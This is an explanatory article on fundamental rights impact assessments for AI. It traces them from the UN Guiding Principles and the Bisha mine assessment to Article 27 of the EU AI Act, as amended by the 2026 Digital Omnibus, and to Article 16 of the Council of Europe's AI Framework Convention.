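# Fundamental rights impact assessments in AI law: Article 27 of the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's HUDERIA

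## From the UN Guiding Principles to a legal duty to assess AI

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a study of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system could harm people's rights, such as privacy or equal treatment, carried out before an organisation starts using the system. Article 27 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires an FRIA from certain organisations that use AI in sensitive areas such as credit and education, although a July 2026 amendment postponed the duty. Also in 2024, the Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation of states, adopted a treaty on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, known as the Framework Convention. States that join it must ensure that AI's risks to all three are assessed. The Council of Europe also offers HUDERIA, an optional method for making these assessments.

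Both instruments build on an older and voluntary practice, which grew up around mines, factories and supply chains.

### The Guiding Principles of 2011

International human rights treaties bind states and generally place no direct legal duties on companies. A firm that profits from forced labour abroad is therefore liable, if at all, under national law. John Ruggie, a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, spent six years on this problem. His work produced the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), or UNGPs, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The UNGPs consist of 31 principles with a commentary, grouped under three pillars.

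The state duty to protect restates existing law. A state must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses by private parties, including companies. It may breach its own obligations if it neglects those steps, but it is not responsible for every abuse a company commits on its territory. Under the corporate responsibility to respect, companies of any size should avoid infringing people's rights and should deal with any harm in which they are involved, even where local law does not require it. Under the third pillar, access to remedy, people harmed by a business need a way to have the harm put right, whether through the courts, a body such as an ombudsman's office, or the company's own complaints procedure.

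The UNGPs are not binding and create no new obligations in international law. They leave the legal liability of companies largely to national legislators. However, they invite legislation by recommending that states consider a "smart mix" of voluntary and mandatory measures and, where appropriate, require due diligence from companies they own or support.

### Due diligence, and which harms come first

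In commerce, due diligence usually means the checks a buyer makes before a deal. Human rights due diligence, described in Principles 17 to 21, is ongoing because a company's operations and surroundings keep changing, and it covers risks to people as well as to the company. It should start early, since the terms of a contract can already raise or lower the risks to people.

A company begins by assessing its actual and potential impacts (Principle 18). It studies the human rights situation where it plans to operate, identifies who might be harmed, lists the rights at stake and projects how the planned activity could affect those people. It should draw on human rights expertise and consult the people concerned directly, allowing for language and other barriers. If it cannot reach them, it should turn to independent sources such as human rights defenders. It repeats the assessment before major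 decisions, when conditions change, and periodically in between.

Next, the company has to act on the findings (Principle 19), which in practice means giving someone the responsibility and the budget. What it should do depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes a harm should stop, and one that contributes to a harm should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its power to change what others do, to reduce the rest. The case is harder when a supplier or customer causes a harm that is linked to the company's products but that the company did not contribute to. The company should then use what leverage it has and try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that doing so might cause.

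The company then tracks whether its response works, using indicators and feedback from the people affected (Principle 20). Finally, it must be ready to tell outsiders what it has done, in enough detail for them to judge whether the response was adequate (Principle 21). It should report formally if there is a risk of severe harm. A company that does all this may still be liable if it causes harm.

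When a company cannot address every harm at once, Principle 24 gives priority to those that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to repair. Severity has three components: scale, scope and "irremediable character". *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN's guide to interpreting the principles, explains these as the gravity of the harm, the number of people affected, and any limits on restoring them to a situation at least equivalent to their previous one. Financial compensation counts only to the extent that it can restore them in this way, so it can make good an underpaid wage but cannot give back years lost to forced labour.

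Ordinary risk assessment weighs how bad an event would be against how likely it is. In human rights due diligence, severity matters more, and likelihood can at most help decide, in some circumstances, which risks to address first. Otherwise a company could keep putting off action on an unlikely threat to a few people's lives because a frequent but minor grievance scored higher.

### A human rights impact assessment: the Bisha mine

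A company can commission a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) to examine one project closely. *Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities* (Kernell and Veiberg, 2020), written for the Danish Institute for Human Rights, defines an HRIA as a process for identifying, understanding, assessing and addressing a business project's adverse effects on people's enjoyment of their rights. The UNGPs do not specifically require an HRIA. It is one tool of due diligence, limited to a particular project and time.

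The assessment of the Bisha mine in Eritrea shows what such a study involves. Nevsun Resources, a Vancouver company, owned 60 per cent of the mine, and Eritrea's state mining corporation owned the rest. Construction began in 2008. Eritrea conscripts its citizens into national service of indefinite length and assigns some of them to state-owned firms. One of these firms, Segen, had a record of allegations that it used conscript labour, and it built part of the mine's infrastructure. Human Rights Watch (2013) interviewed former workers, some of whom said that Segen had sent them to Bisha as conscripts. Nevsun acknowledged that it had at first carried out no human rights due diligence. It later introduced screening, but Segen would not let it interview Segen's employees or inspect their housing. When Nevsun tried to expand the mine without Segen in 2012, the government objected and Segen returned.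 In the UNGPs' terms, Nevsun had little leverage, and it had not examined the risk while it could still have stayed out of the project.

The HRIA came after all this. Todd Romaine, Nevsun's vice-president for corporate social responsibility, told Canadian parliamentarians that the company had commissioned it partly "to address historic stakeholder concerns". The study, LKL International Consulting's *Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Bisha Mine in Eritrea* (2014), had eight steps. The consultants reviewed the mine's contracts and policies, then Eritrean law and treaty commitments, and drew up worksheets of questions and indicators for each human rights issue. They visited in October 2013 and formally interviewed 44 people. They then identified the main issues and returned in January 2014 to interview 36 people, partly to check what they had heard. The remaining steps were recommendations,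 a report, and a plan for discussing it with the people concerned.

The consultants found no evidence of child labour. Internal and external experts identified water as a leading long-term risk, though village leaders had complained only of dust and noise. On forced labour, the consultants described the screening procedures that the mine had used since 2009 and recommended extending them, along with a complaints procedure, to other contractors. They chose not to try to confirm or deny allegations about the past, and proposed strengthening the channels through which people could bring such complaints.

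The gravest allegation, forced labour, therefore remained unresolved. A UN report of June 2015 accused Nevsun of using forced labour at the mine, but an updated assessment by LKL found no evidence of it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nevsun releases new report on Eritrean operations, refuting forced labour findings* (2015). Three former workers, who had escaped Eritrea between 2011 and 2013, sued the company in Canada. They said they had worked at least twelve hours a day, six days a week, in heat close to 50 degrees. The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Nevsun Resources Ltd. v. Araya* (2020), allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether Nevsun was liable. Nevsun settled in October 2020 for an undisclosed amount, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nevsun lawsuit (re Bisha mine, Eritrea)*.

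A settlement does not establish what happened. But the claimants had left Eritrea before LKL's first visit, and LKL's list of interviewees (employees, managers, officials, business partners, contractors and traditional leaders) does not include former workers abroad. An assessment that starts years after the event and is paid for by the company it examines can easily miss the people with the most to report.

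### From sites to software

The usual HRIA methods suited a place like Bisha. Kernell and Veiberg explain that the designers of these methods modelled them on environmental and social assessments of large physical projects. A digital product is not confined to one site. It may change quickly and operate on a large scale, and it can harm people who have never used it, for instance when someone posts their personal details online and violence follows.

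The Danish guidance keeps the substance of an HRIA and adapts it to such products, in five phases: planning and scoping; data collection and analysis of the context; analysis of impacts; prevention, mitigation and remediation; and reporting and evaluation. All five phases include consultation with affected people. The guidance also addresses buyers of technology, such as public bodies or a bank that uses an algorithm to judge credit risk.

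By 2020 a few assessments had been published, though the guidance does not endorse their quality. In 2018 consultants examined Facebook's part in human rights harms in Sri Lanka, spending about two weeks in the country and interviewing about thirty civil society organisations and other experts. The telecoms company Telia commissioned assessments of its subsidiaries in six Eurasian countries after announcing that it would sell them. Google had a planned service for recognising celebrities in video assessed during development, which is much closer to what the AI Act now requires.

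All of this remained voluntary. Kernell and Veiberg warn of companies that regard their human rights work as done once the report is finished. Due diligence has also spread unevenly. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found in *Companies must live up to their human rights, climate and environmental responsibilities* (November 2026) that many companies still address human rights and environmental risks separately or not at all.

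### What changes when the law requires it

The European Union and the Council of Europe have now both made assessment an obligation, but by different means. EU regulations, including the AI Act, apply directly to companies and public bodies in all 27 member states, and national parliaments do not have to enact them. The Council of Europe is a separate organisation with 46 member states, including all those of the EU, and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its treaties bind only the states that ratify them. A company acquires duties under such a treaty when a state passes a law or takes some other measure to carry it out.

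The two also differ in vocabulary. EU lawyers speak of "fundamental rights" where international lawyers speak of "human rights", but the substance is similar.

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring program to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. For the FRIA, these are systems used in one of the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit, education or policing. Certain deployers must carry out the FRIA, including the bank in this example.

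The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the FRIA to the HRIA but argues that copying the older models is inadequate, partly because of timing. Companies have mainly used HRIAs to respond to critical situations (Bisha is one of his examples), whereas a FRIA must precede the use of the system. This changes practice more than principle, since the UNGPs already recommend assessment before a new activity begins.

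Another difference is that a traditional HRIA lists possible remedies and leaves the company to decide which to adopt. Under the AI Act, Mantelero argues, the deployer must use the results to prevent or mitigate the risk. This claim depends more than his others on the exact wording of the statute. The duty also has a practical limit, because a deployer often cannot redesign a product it has bought. The provider can, and the Act separately makes fundamental rights part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

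Mantelero also expects a FRIA to concern fewer rights than an assessment of a project such as a mine. A mine affects the land, water, health and working lives of one district, while an AI product may be sold worldwide but affect only a few rights. He makes exceptions for "smart city" projects and for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which have so many uses that any right may be at stake. His forecast is sensible, but assessors should not rely on it to decide which rights to examine. Kernell and Veiberg caution that an assessment confined from the outset to privacy or discrimination will have blind spots.

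The AI Act is essentially a product safety law, and such laws allow some remaining danger if a product is useful enough. Mantelero maintains that this reasoning cannot extend to fundamental rights. A deployer may restrict a right when doing so is necessary and proportionate to protect a competing interest, which is the test courts already apply, but may not simply weigh a high risk to people's rights against an economic gain.

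### Why a data protection assessment was not enough

European organisations were already familiar with one compulsory assessment, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a DPIA before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The organisation responsible must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. If it cannot reduce the risk, it must consult the data protection authority.

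During the drafting of the AI Act, opponents of the FRIA argued that the DPIA made it superfluous. Their argument had some merit, because Article 35 of the GDPR refers to "rights and freedoms" in general, not only privacy. Mantelero himself grants that the two assessments share their main features: both come before use, centre on rights, need repeating as circumstances change, and depend on expert judgement. But the FRIA is broader in scope, since it considers every right the system may affect, while a DPIA starts from the processing of data.

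He objects to relying on the DPIA partly because assessors who approach other rights through data protection end up justifying their decisions in its categories, such as whether the organisation collected more data than it needed, which hides their reasoning about the other rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for EU-funded researchers, gives the example of a companion robot in a school. The robot may suggest values to the children who talk to it, which affects their freedom of thought and their right to education, even if it handles their data impeccably.

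The other part of the objection is about practice. Mantelero finds that organisations give rights other than data protection minimal attention and little analysis in their DPIAs. He relies on an earlier study he wrote with Maria Samantha Esposito, and outsiders will struggle to test the finding because the GDPR does not require anyone to publish a DPIA.

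## Article 27 of the EU AI Act: who must assess, and how the duty was narrowed

### From Parliament's draft to the final deal

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not require a FRIA. The European Institute of Public Administration explains in *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI* that the proposal placed most duties on providers. An organisation that used a high-risk system would have had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and use the provider's information in any DPIA. It would not have had to examine how the system might affect people's rights in the organisation's own setting.

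The Act needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments and is unrelated to the Council of Europe. In June 2022, two parliamentary committees debated about 3,000 amendments. Brando Benifei, who was steering the bill through one of them, called the FRIA a "crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments to protect fundamental rights*. The Council adopted its position that December without including a FRIA. Parliament included one in its position in June 2023, as a new Article 29a.

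Article 29a (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) applied to every deployer, public or private, of a system listed in Annex III. The only exception was critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and water supply. Before using the system, the deployer had to set out its purpose, where and for how long it would operate, and whom it was likely to affect. The deployer also had to verify that the use complied with fundamental rights law and identify foreseeable effects on rights, marginalised people and the environment. Finally, it needed a detailed plan for mitigating the harms it found, and arrangements for human oversight, complaints and redress.

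A deployer that could not produce such a plan was not allowed to use the system and had to inform the provider and the national authority. This was the strictest rule in Parliament's text, but it did not limit how much harm could remain once a deployer had a plan.

Deployers also had to notify the authority and involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible, allowing six weeks for replies. Small and medium-sized enterprises were exempt from this step but still had to carry out the assessment. Only public authorities and certain companies had to publish a summary of the results.

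Civil society groups had campaigned for such a duty. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), in *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023), welcomed that the duty bound companies as well as public institutions. In September 2023, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating, more than a hundred academics signed an appeal to keep the FRIA in the Act.

Opponents in government and industry objected to the overlap with the DPIA and to the burden on deployers. Parliament had tried to meet both objections in its text by letting deployers reuse earlier assessments and requiring them to carry out the FRIA together with any DPIA. The complaint about burden still had some merit, because a small firm that screened job applicants with AI would have had to examine every right at stake and write a mitigation plan.

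Negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online. The FRIA remained as Article 27, but most private companies no longer had to carry one out. The final text also dropped the compulsory consultation, the environmental question, the check against fundamental rights law and the ban on using a system without a mitigation plan.

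### The six elements

The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the article in its current wording in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A FRIA has six elements, which a bank that scores loan applicants might address as follows:

- **(a) The deployer's processes** in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose. The bank would describe where the score enters a loan decision and who sees it.
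- **(b) The period and frequency of use.** The bank might score every application for the next three years.
- **(c) The categories of people and groups** likely to be affected in this context. Besides applicants in general, these could include recent immigrants with short credit histories.
- **(d) The specific risks of harm** to those people, taking into account the information that the provider must supply. If the provider reports that the scores are less accurate for people with short histories, the bank would have to consider wrongful refusals.
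- **(e) Human oversight**, as the instructions for use describe it. The bank would say which staff can question or override a score.
- **(f) The measures to be taken if the risks materialise**, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms. A refused applicant might, for example, be able to ask for a fresh decision.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases the deployer may rely on a FRIA it has already done, or on an existing impact assessment by the provider. If the deployer considers, while using the system, that any of the six elements has changed, it must update the information. The deployer judges whether two cases are similar and whether anything has changed, so an inattentive deployer may never revisit its assessment.

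After the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, by sending it a completed template. The deployer may be exempt from this duty when an authority has allowed the urgent use of a system for exceptional reasons, such as public security. Article 27 does not require the deployer to get approval or wait for an answer. The GDPR is stricter on this point because it requires consultation when high risks remain.

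### Who has to carry one out

Public bodies and private entities that provide public services must carry out a FRIA for any Annex III system they deploy, except in critical infrastructure. Other deployers must do so only if they use AI to judge the creditworthiness of individuals, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

| Deployer and use | FRIA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public hospital triaging emergency patients | Yes | The hospital is a public body, and Annex III covers emergency triage |
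| Private school selecting pupils | Probably | Annex III covers admissions, and education can count as a public service |
| Bank scoring individuals' credit | Yes | Article 27 covers every deployer of such a system |
| Motor insurer setting premiums | No | Annex III covers only life and health insurance |
| Private employer screening CVs | No | The use is high-risk, but the employer provides no public service |

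The hospital would have to carry out a FRIA for software that ranks candidates for nursing posts, because Article 27 covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and recruitment software is on that list. It would generally not have to do so for a program that reads X-rays, even one that missed tumours more often in some groups of patients than in others. Such a program is usually high-risk because it is a medical device, which brings it under Annex I instead.

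The private school is a less certain case because the Act does not define "public services". Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, links them to tasks in the public interest and mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. A private school that teaches the national curriculum clearly fits this description, but a commercial language school may not. Read literally, the condition concerns the deployer rather than the particular use, so a private school that screened CVs with AI would owe a FRIA, while a supermarket using the same software would not.

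The supermarket would still have other duties under Article 26, because recruitment software is high-risk. It must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and inform the applicants. The motor insurer has none of these duties for its pricing software, because it is not high-risk.

A provider can also take a system out of the high-risk category, and so out of Article 27, if the system performs only a simple or preparatory task such as handling files. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) warned in *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) that such systems can still affect people's rights if their results are inaccurate. It asked for a narrow reading of this "filter" and asked the Commission and national authorities to monitor its use.

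### Must the deployer prevent harm?

Element (f) concerns measures to be taken "in the case of the materialisation of those risks". On its face, this means planning a response to harm that has already occurred, which is hard to reconcile with Mantelero's view that the deployer must prevent or mitigate the risk.

The drafting history also weakens his argument. Parliament's text had required a detailed mitigation plan and banned use without one. The negotiators replaced the plan with the present wording and removed the ban. Recital 96 repeats the new wording, so a drafting error is unlikely.

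On the other hand, requiring an assessment before first use would have little point if a deployer that found a serious risk could respond only by preparing for complaints. Human oversight, element (e), is partly preventive, since a member of staff can catch a wrong score before the bank refuses a loan. Recital 96 also describes oversight and complaint procedures as possible ways to mitigate risks.

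Article 26 helps to close the gap. A deployer with reason to think that using a system as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. A FRIA could supply that reason. But because the rule requires the deployer to suspend use, it fits a system already in operation better than one that has not started. Other law also prohibits a public body from discriminating, whatever its FRIA contains.

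The narrower reading of element (f) is therefore more natural. Even under that reading, a deployer that foresees unlawful discrimination and goes ahead without addressing it will probably break some rule, though perhaps not Article 27.

### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act before its high-risk rules had taken effect. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, responded to the final compromise in *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with ECNL, Amnesty International and six other organisations. They reported that industry had pressed to remove or replace the FRIA. They welcomed its survival but urged legislators to reject the amendments as a whole. This account comes from industry's opponents and does not distinguish the companies that wanted the FRIA abolished from those that wanted a single form for both assessments.

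Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July.

The Omnibus rewrote Article 27(4), which governs how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. Under the old version, if a DPIA already met some of Article 27's obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" it. The new version lets the deployer cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. Some online copies of the Act, such as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, have shown the old version.

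EDRi and its partners accept cross-references where a DPIA covers the point, but they fear that deployers will declare the whole FRIA covered and never carry it out. The wording does not allow this, because it permits a cross-reference only for obligations that the DPIA already meets, and only "when conducting" a FRIA. A DPIA on a credit-scoring system may describe the bank's processes well enough for element (a), but it cannot supply element (d) if it considers only data security. Whether deployers respect this limit depends on whether authorities read the assessments submitted to them.

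The Omnibus also postponed the FRIA duty by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to its preamble, the reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will apply the rules. EDRi and its partners reply that the EU should have dealt with those delays through guidance and funding instead of reopening the law.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market by December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. However, if a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A public hospital therefore has until then to comply for the triage software it already uses, but a bank with an older, unchanged scoring system may never have to carry out a FRIA for it.

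According to the preamble, the exemption also covers units sold after the deadline if one unit of the same model was sold before it and the design has not changed. A bank that bought such a unit in 2029 could argue that it was exempt. EDRi and its partners point out that this rewards providers for getting systems onto the market early. For private deployers, the transitional rule could remove more assessments than the new Article 27(4) does.

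### How strong are the criticisms?

The exemption of most private deployers is the largest loss from Parliament's version, and the criticism of it is sound. A private employer's software can shut someone out of work as effectively as a ministry's, and Annex III already treats both as high-risk. Defenders of the exemption can say that the duty still covers public bodies because people cannot avoid the state, and credit and insurance decisions because they affect access to essential services. They can add that other companies still have duties under Article 26 and often have to carry out a DPIA. But none of the Article 26 duties requires an employer to work out beforehand whom its software might wrongly reject.

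The lack of a FRIA duty for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, is easier to defend. A FRIA examines one use in one setting, which the developer of a model with thousands of uses cannot know. The Act gives providers different duties. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights throughout the system's life. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. Neither article covers a less capable model in a product that is not high-risk.

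Consultation is now optional. Recital 96 suggests only that deployers "could involve" affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. A fixed six-week consultation would have been a heavy burden for a small town council, and equality bodies might have received more requests than they could answer. But the people who run a system often do not see how it affects others. FRA interviewed providers, deployers and experts in five countries and found that providers generally knew about risks to privacy and non-discrimination but that many did not consider other rights. For example, providers of tools that assess children's reading often failed to consider the right to education, which parents and teachers might well have raised.

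The Act requires only partial publication of FRIAs. A public authority must register its use of an Annex III system in an EU database and include a summary of the FRIA's findings. Banks, insurers and private schools have no such duty. For policing, migration and border control, the entry goes into a section closed to the public and omits the summary. Some secrecy is reasonable where disclosure would help suspects evade the police. But the rule covers these fields entirely, not just sensitive details, so the public will learn least about some of the most intrusive uses.

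National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents they need for their work through the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus requires the authority to provide these documents without undue delay. EDRi and its partners would have preferred direct access under the Act and expect that going through the authority will slow these bodies down. The bodies keep any power that other laws give them to approach a deployer directly.

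The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain provisions, which include deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 27. A deployer that ignores the FRIA may still face penalties, because member states must provide effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act. The amounts may differ widely between countries, and each state decides whether, and how far, its own public bodies can be fined.

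The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises part of the Act, can go further and impose those EU-level fines for breaches of any applicable provision. But its remit is narrow, mainly covering systems that a company built on its own general-purpose model or that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. It covers a deployer only if the deployer, or a company in the same group, is also the provider. A hospital or bank that buys its software from an outside supplier remains under national supervision.

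FRA concluded that self-assessment works only with independent oversight by well-resourced bodies that have expertise in fundamental rights. Such oversight matters more for Article 27 than the size of any fine, because an understaffed market surveillance authority can receive thousands of completed templates and examine almost none of them.

### The draft template

The AI Office published a draft of the template on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The office drew up the questionnaire, which follows the six elements of Article 27(1), with input from FRA. Deployers will have to use the final template, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

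A draft explanatory notice accompanying the template explains which deployers must carry out a FRIA, when they must do so, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. This could make borderline cases such as the private school more predictable, although only the courts can give a binding interpretation. Neither document can restore the consultation or the bar on use that the negotiators removed in 2023.

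The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. If too many apply, it may choose among them to cover different uses, organisation sizes and member states. The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027.

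## The Council of Europe's AI convention: a duty placed on states

The Framework Convention, unlike the AI Act, binds governments, and it leaves them wide freedom in choosing how to identify and reduce AI's risks.

### From recommendations to a treaty

The Council of Europe began with non-binding texts. In February 2019 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, issued a declaration on the manipulative capabilities of algorithms. In April 2020 the Committee issued a recommendation to states on how algorithmic systems affect human rights. The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, passed a series of resolutions on AI the same year and called for a binding instrument that would cover companies as well as states.

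The Committee of Ministers had already set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) in September 2019 to examine whether a treaty was feasible. The fullest account of what followed is Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, which draws on documents and seven interviews, mostly with participants. CAHAI's feasibility study of December 2020 favoured a new binding treaty over a voluntary text or changes to existing treaties. Respondents to a 2021 consultation broadly supported a binding treaty but disagreed about whether to regulate companies directly. CAHAI finished its work that December with an outline of what a treaty might contain.

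The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) replaced it in 2022 and negotiated the text. Only member states could vote. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, also took part, and 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry attended as observers. Governments kept these observers out of the drafting group, arguing that this would save time and let states speak candidly after a series of leaks.

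The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, did not want a treaty that conflicted with the draft AI Act, so it slowed the process until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious talks began only in spring 2023 and finished in March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

### The dispute over companies

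The United States would accept binding rules for public bodies and their contractors, but not for other companies. Hoxtell attributes this to the limits of American law at the time, when Congress had not settled on an approach to AI and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators therefore wanted an "opt-in", under which the treaty would apply to companies only in states that chose to include them. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them. The Commission preferred an "opt-out", which would cover companies unless a state exempted them.

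The talks reached a stalemate in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty covered private companies.

Germany, France, Spain and several other EU governments did not fully support the Commission. They cared more about attracting many countries to the treaty than about a demanding text. They could accept a less demanding one because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. Companies put up little resistance. They saw early on that the treaty would create no direct duties for them, and their attendance fell considerably after the working draft of July 2023.

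The strongest objections came from outside the negotiating governments. About a hundred organisations signed ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), asking for the convention to cover the public and private sectors equally, with no blanket exemption for national security or defence. The signatories included Reporters Without Borders and EUROMIL, a European body of military associations and trade unions. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2024), had supported a binding treaty from the beginning but called the text a "missed opportunity", according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*.

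The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had to give an opinion before the treaty could be adopted. Its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024) welcomed the treaty but called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole". It argued that states already have a duty to protect people from abuses by private parties, under both the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and the UNGPs. A treaty that lets states choose how far to regulate companies is hard to reconcile with that duty. PACE adopted the opinion unanimously, but the final text contains none of the changes it proposed to Articles 3 and 16.

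### What Article 3 settled

Under Article 3 of the convention, a state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). If a benefits office hires a firm to run its fraud-detection software, the firm's work falls under the same rules as the office's.

For all other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can amend the declaration at any time.

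The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) helps readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. According to the report, "other appropriate measures" need not include new legislation and may be voluntary, but a state must do more than acknowledge the risks. Hoxtell's conclusion that the opt-in side won is true of the full set of obligations, but no state may ignore private companies altogether.

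The two main negotiators, the United States and the EU, reversed roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that a government with a poor human rights record, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on its security services. EU governments, whose position prevailed, regarded security as a national matter. They had insisted on excluding it from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

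States therefore do not have to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of" their national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. PACE had wanted to exempt only activities that were *necessary* for security, a stricter test that a government would have had to show it met. The convention still covers ordinary policing when national security is not at stake, and dual-use systems when they serve other purposes. It does not provide for anyone to check a government's claim that a use concerns national security. Human rights law still applies to such a use, so a person under surveillance may have a case before the European Court of Human Rights, but the AI convention does not require the government to assess the risks.

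The treaty excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's statute, which places defence outside the organisation's work.

Research and development are exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that trains a face-recognition system on volunteers' photographs would probably be exempt, but a trial of the same system on passers-by in a railway station would not. Civil society groups had asked for obligations from the design stage, but governments resisted for fear of stifling innovation.

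### Article 16, clause by clause

Article 16 contains the duty to assess. Much of it resembles the due diligence that the UNGPs ask of companies, as the table shows.

| Clause | What it requires | Nearest counterpart in the UNGPs |
|---|---|---|
| 16(1) | Measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, considering actual and potential impacts | Principles 18 and 19: assess impacts and act on the findings |
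| 16(2)(a) | Account of the system's context and intended use | Principle 18: study the setting |
| 16(2)(b) | Account of the severity and probability of impacts | Principle 24: severity comes first |
| 16(2)(c) | Consideration, where appropriate, of the views of stakeholders, in particular people whose rights may be affected | Principle 18: consult them |
| 16(2)(d) | Repetition throughout the system's life | Principle 17: due diligence is ongoing |
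| 16(2)(e) | Monitoring for risks and harm | Principle 20: track results |
| 16(2)(f) | Documentation of risks, impacts and how they are managed | Principle 21, in part: report to outsiders |
| 16(2)(g) | Testing, where appropriate, before first use and after significant changes | None |
| 16(3) | Measures that seek to ensure that harms are adequately addressed | Principle 19: act on the findings |
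| 16(4) | An assessment by the state of whether some uses call for a moratorium, a ban or another measure | None |

The measures must also be "graduated and differentiated", which means a state can ask for more where the risks are greater. An office that uses AI to sort its post might have to do almost nothing, while a benefits office that uses AI to select claims for fraud checks might have to consider how many claimants could wrongly lose their income, consult claimants' groups, test the software and keep monitoring it for errors.

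Several clauses are weaker than their counterparts. Article 16 lists severity and probability side by side, so a state could accept a method that gives a low score to a grave but unlikely harm. The explanatory report reduces this danger by adding duration and reversibility to the factors assessors should consider. Clause (c) requires people's views to be considered "where appropriate", but does not require anyone to meet those people. Clause (f) requires records but not publication, although the explanatory report suggests that documentation may include public reporting of harm.

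Article 16 is broader than the UNGPs in one respect, because the treaty covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. A tool that flooded a public consultation with invented comments might not violate any identifiable person's rights, but it would still be a risk to assess.

Article 16(4) has no equivalent in the UNGPs' process for companies, because bans are a matter for states. It obliges a state only to *assess the need* for a ban on uses that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. PACE wanted to require states to set up mechanisms for bans and limits.

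### What a duty on states means

If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person cannot claim that the bank broke Article 16 and must rely on the state's own laws. Those laws may not have to change. The treaty repeatedly requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government may conclude that its existing discrimination and data protection laws are enough.

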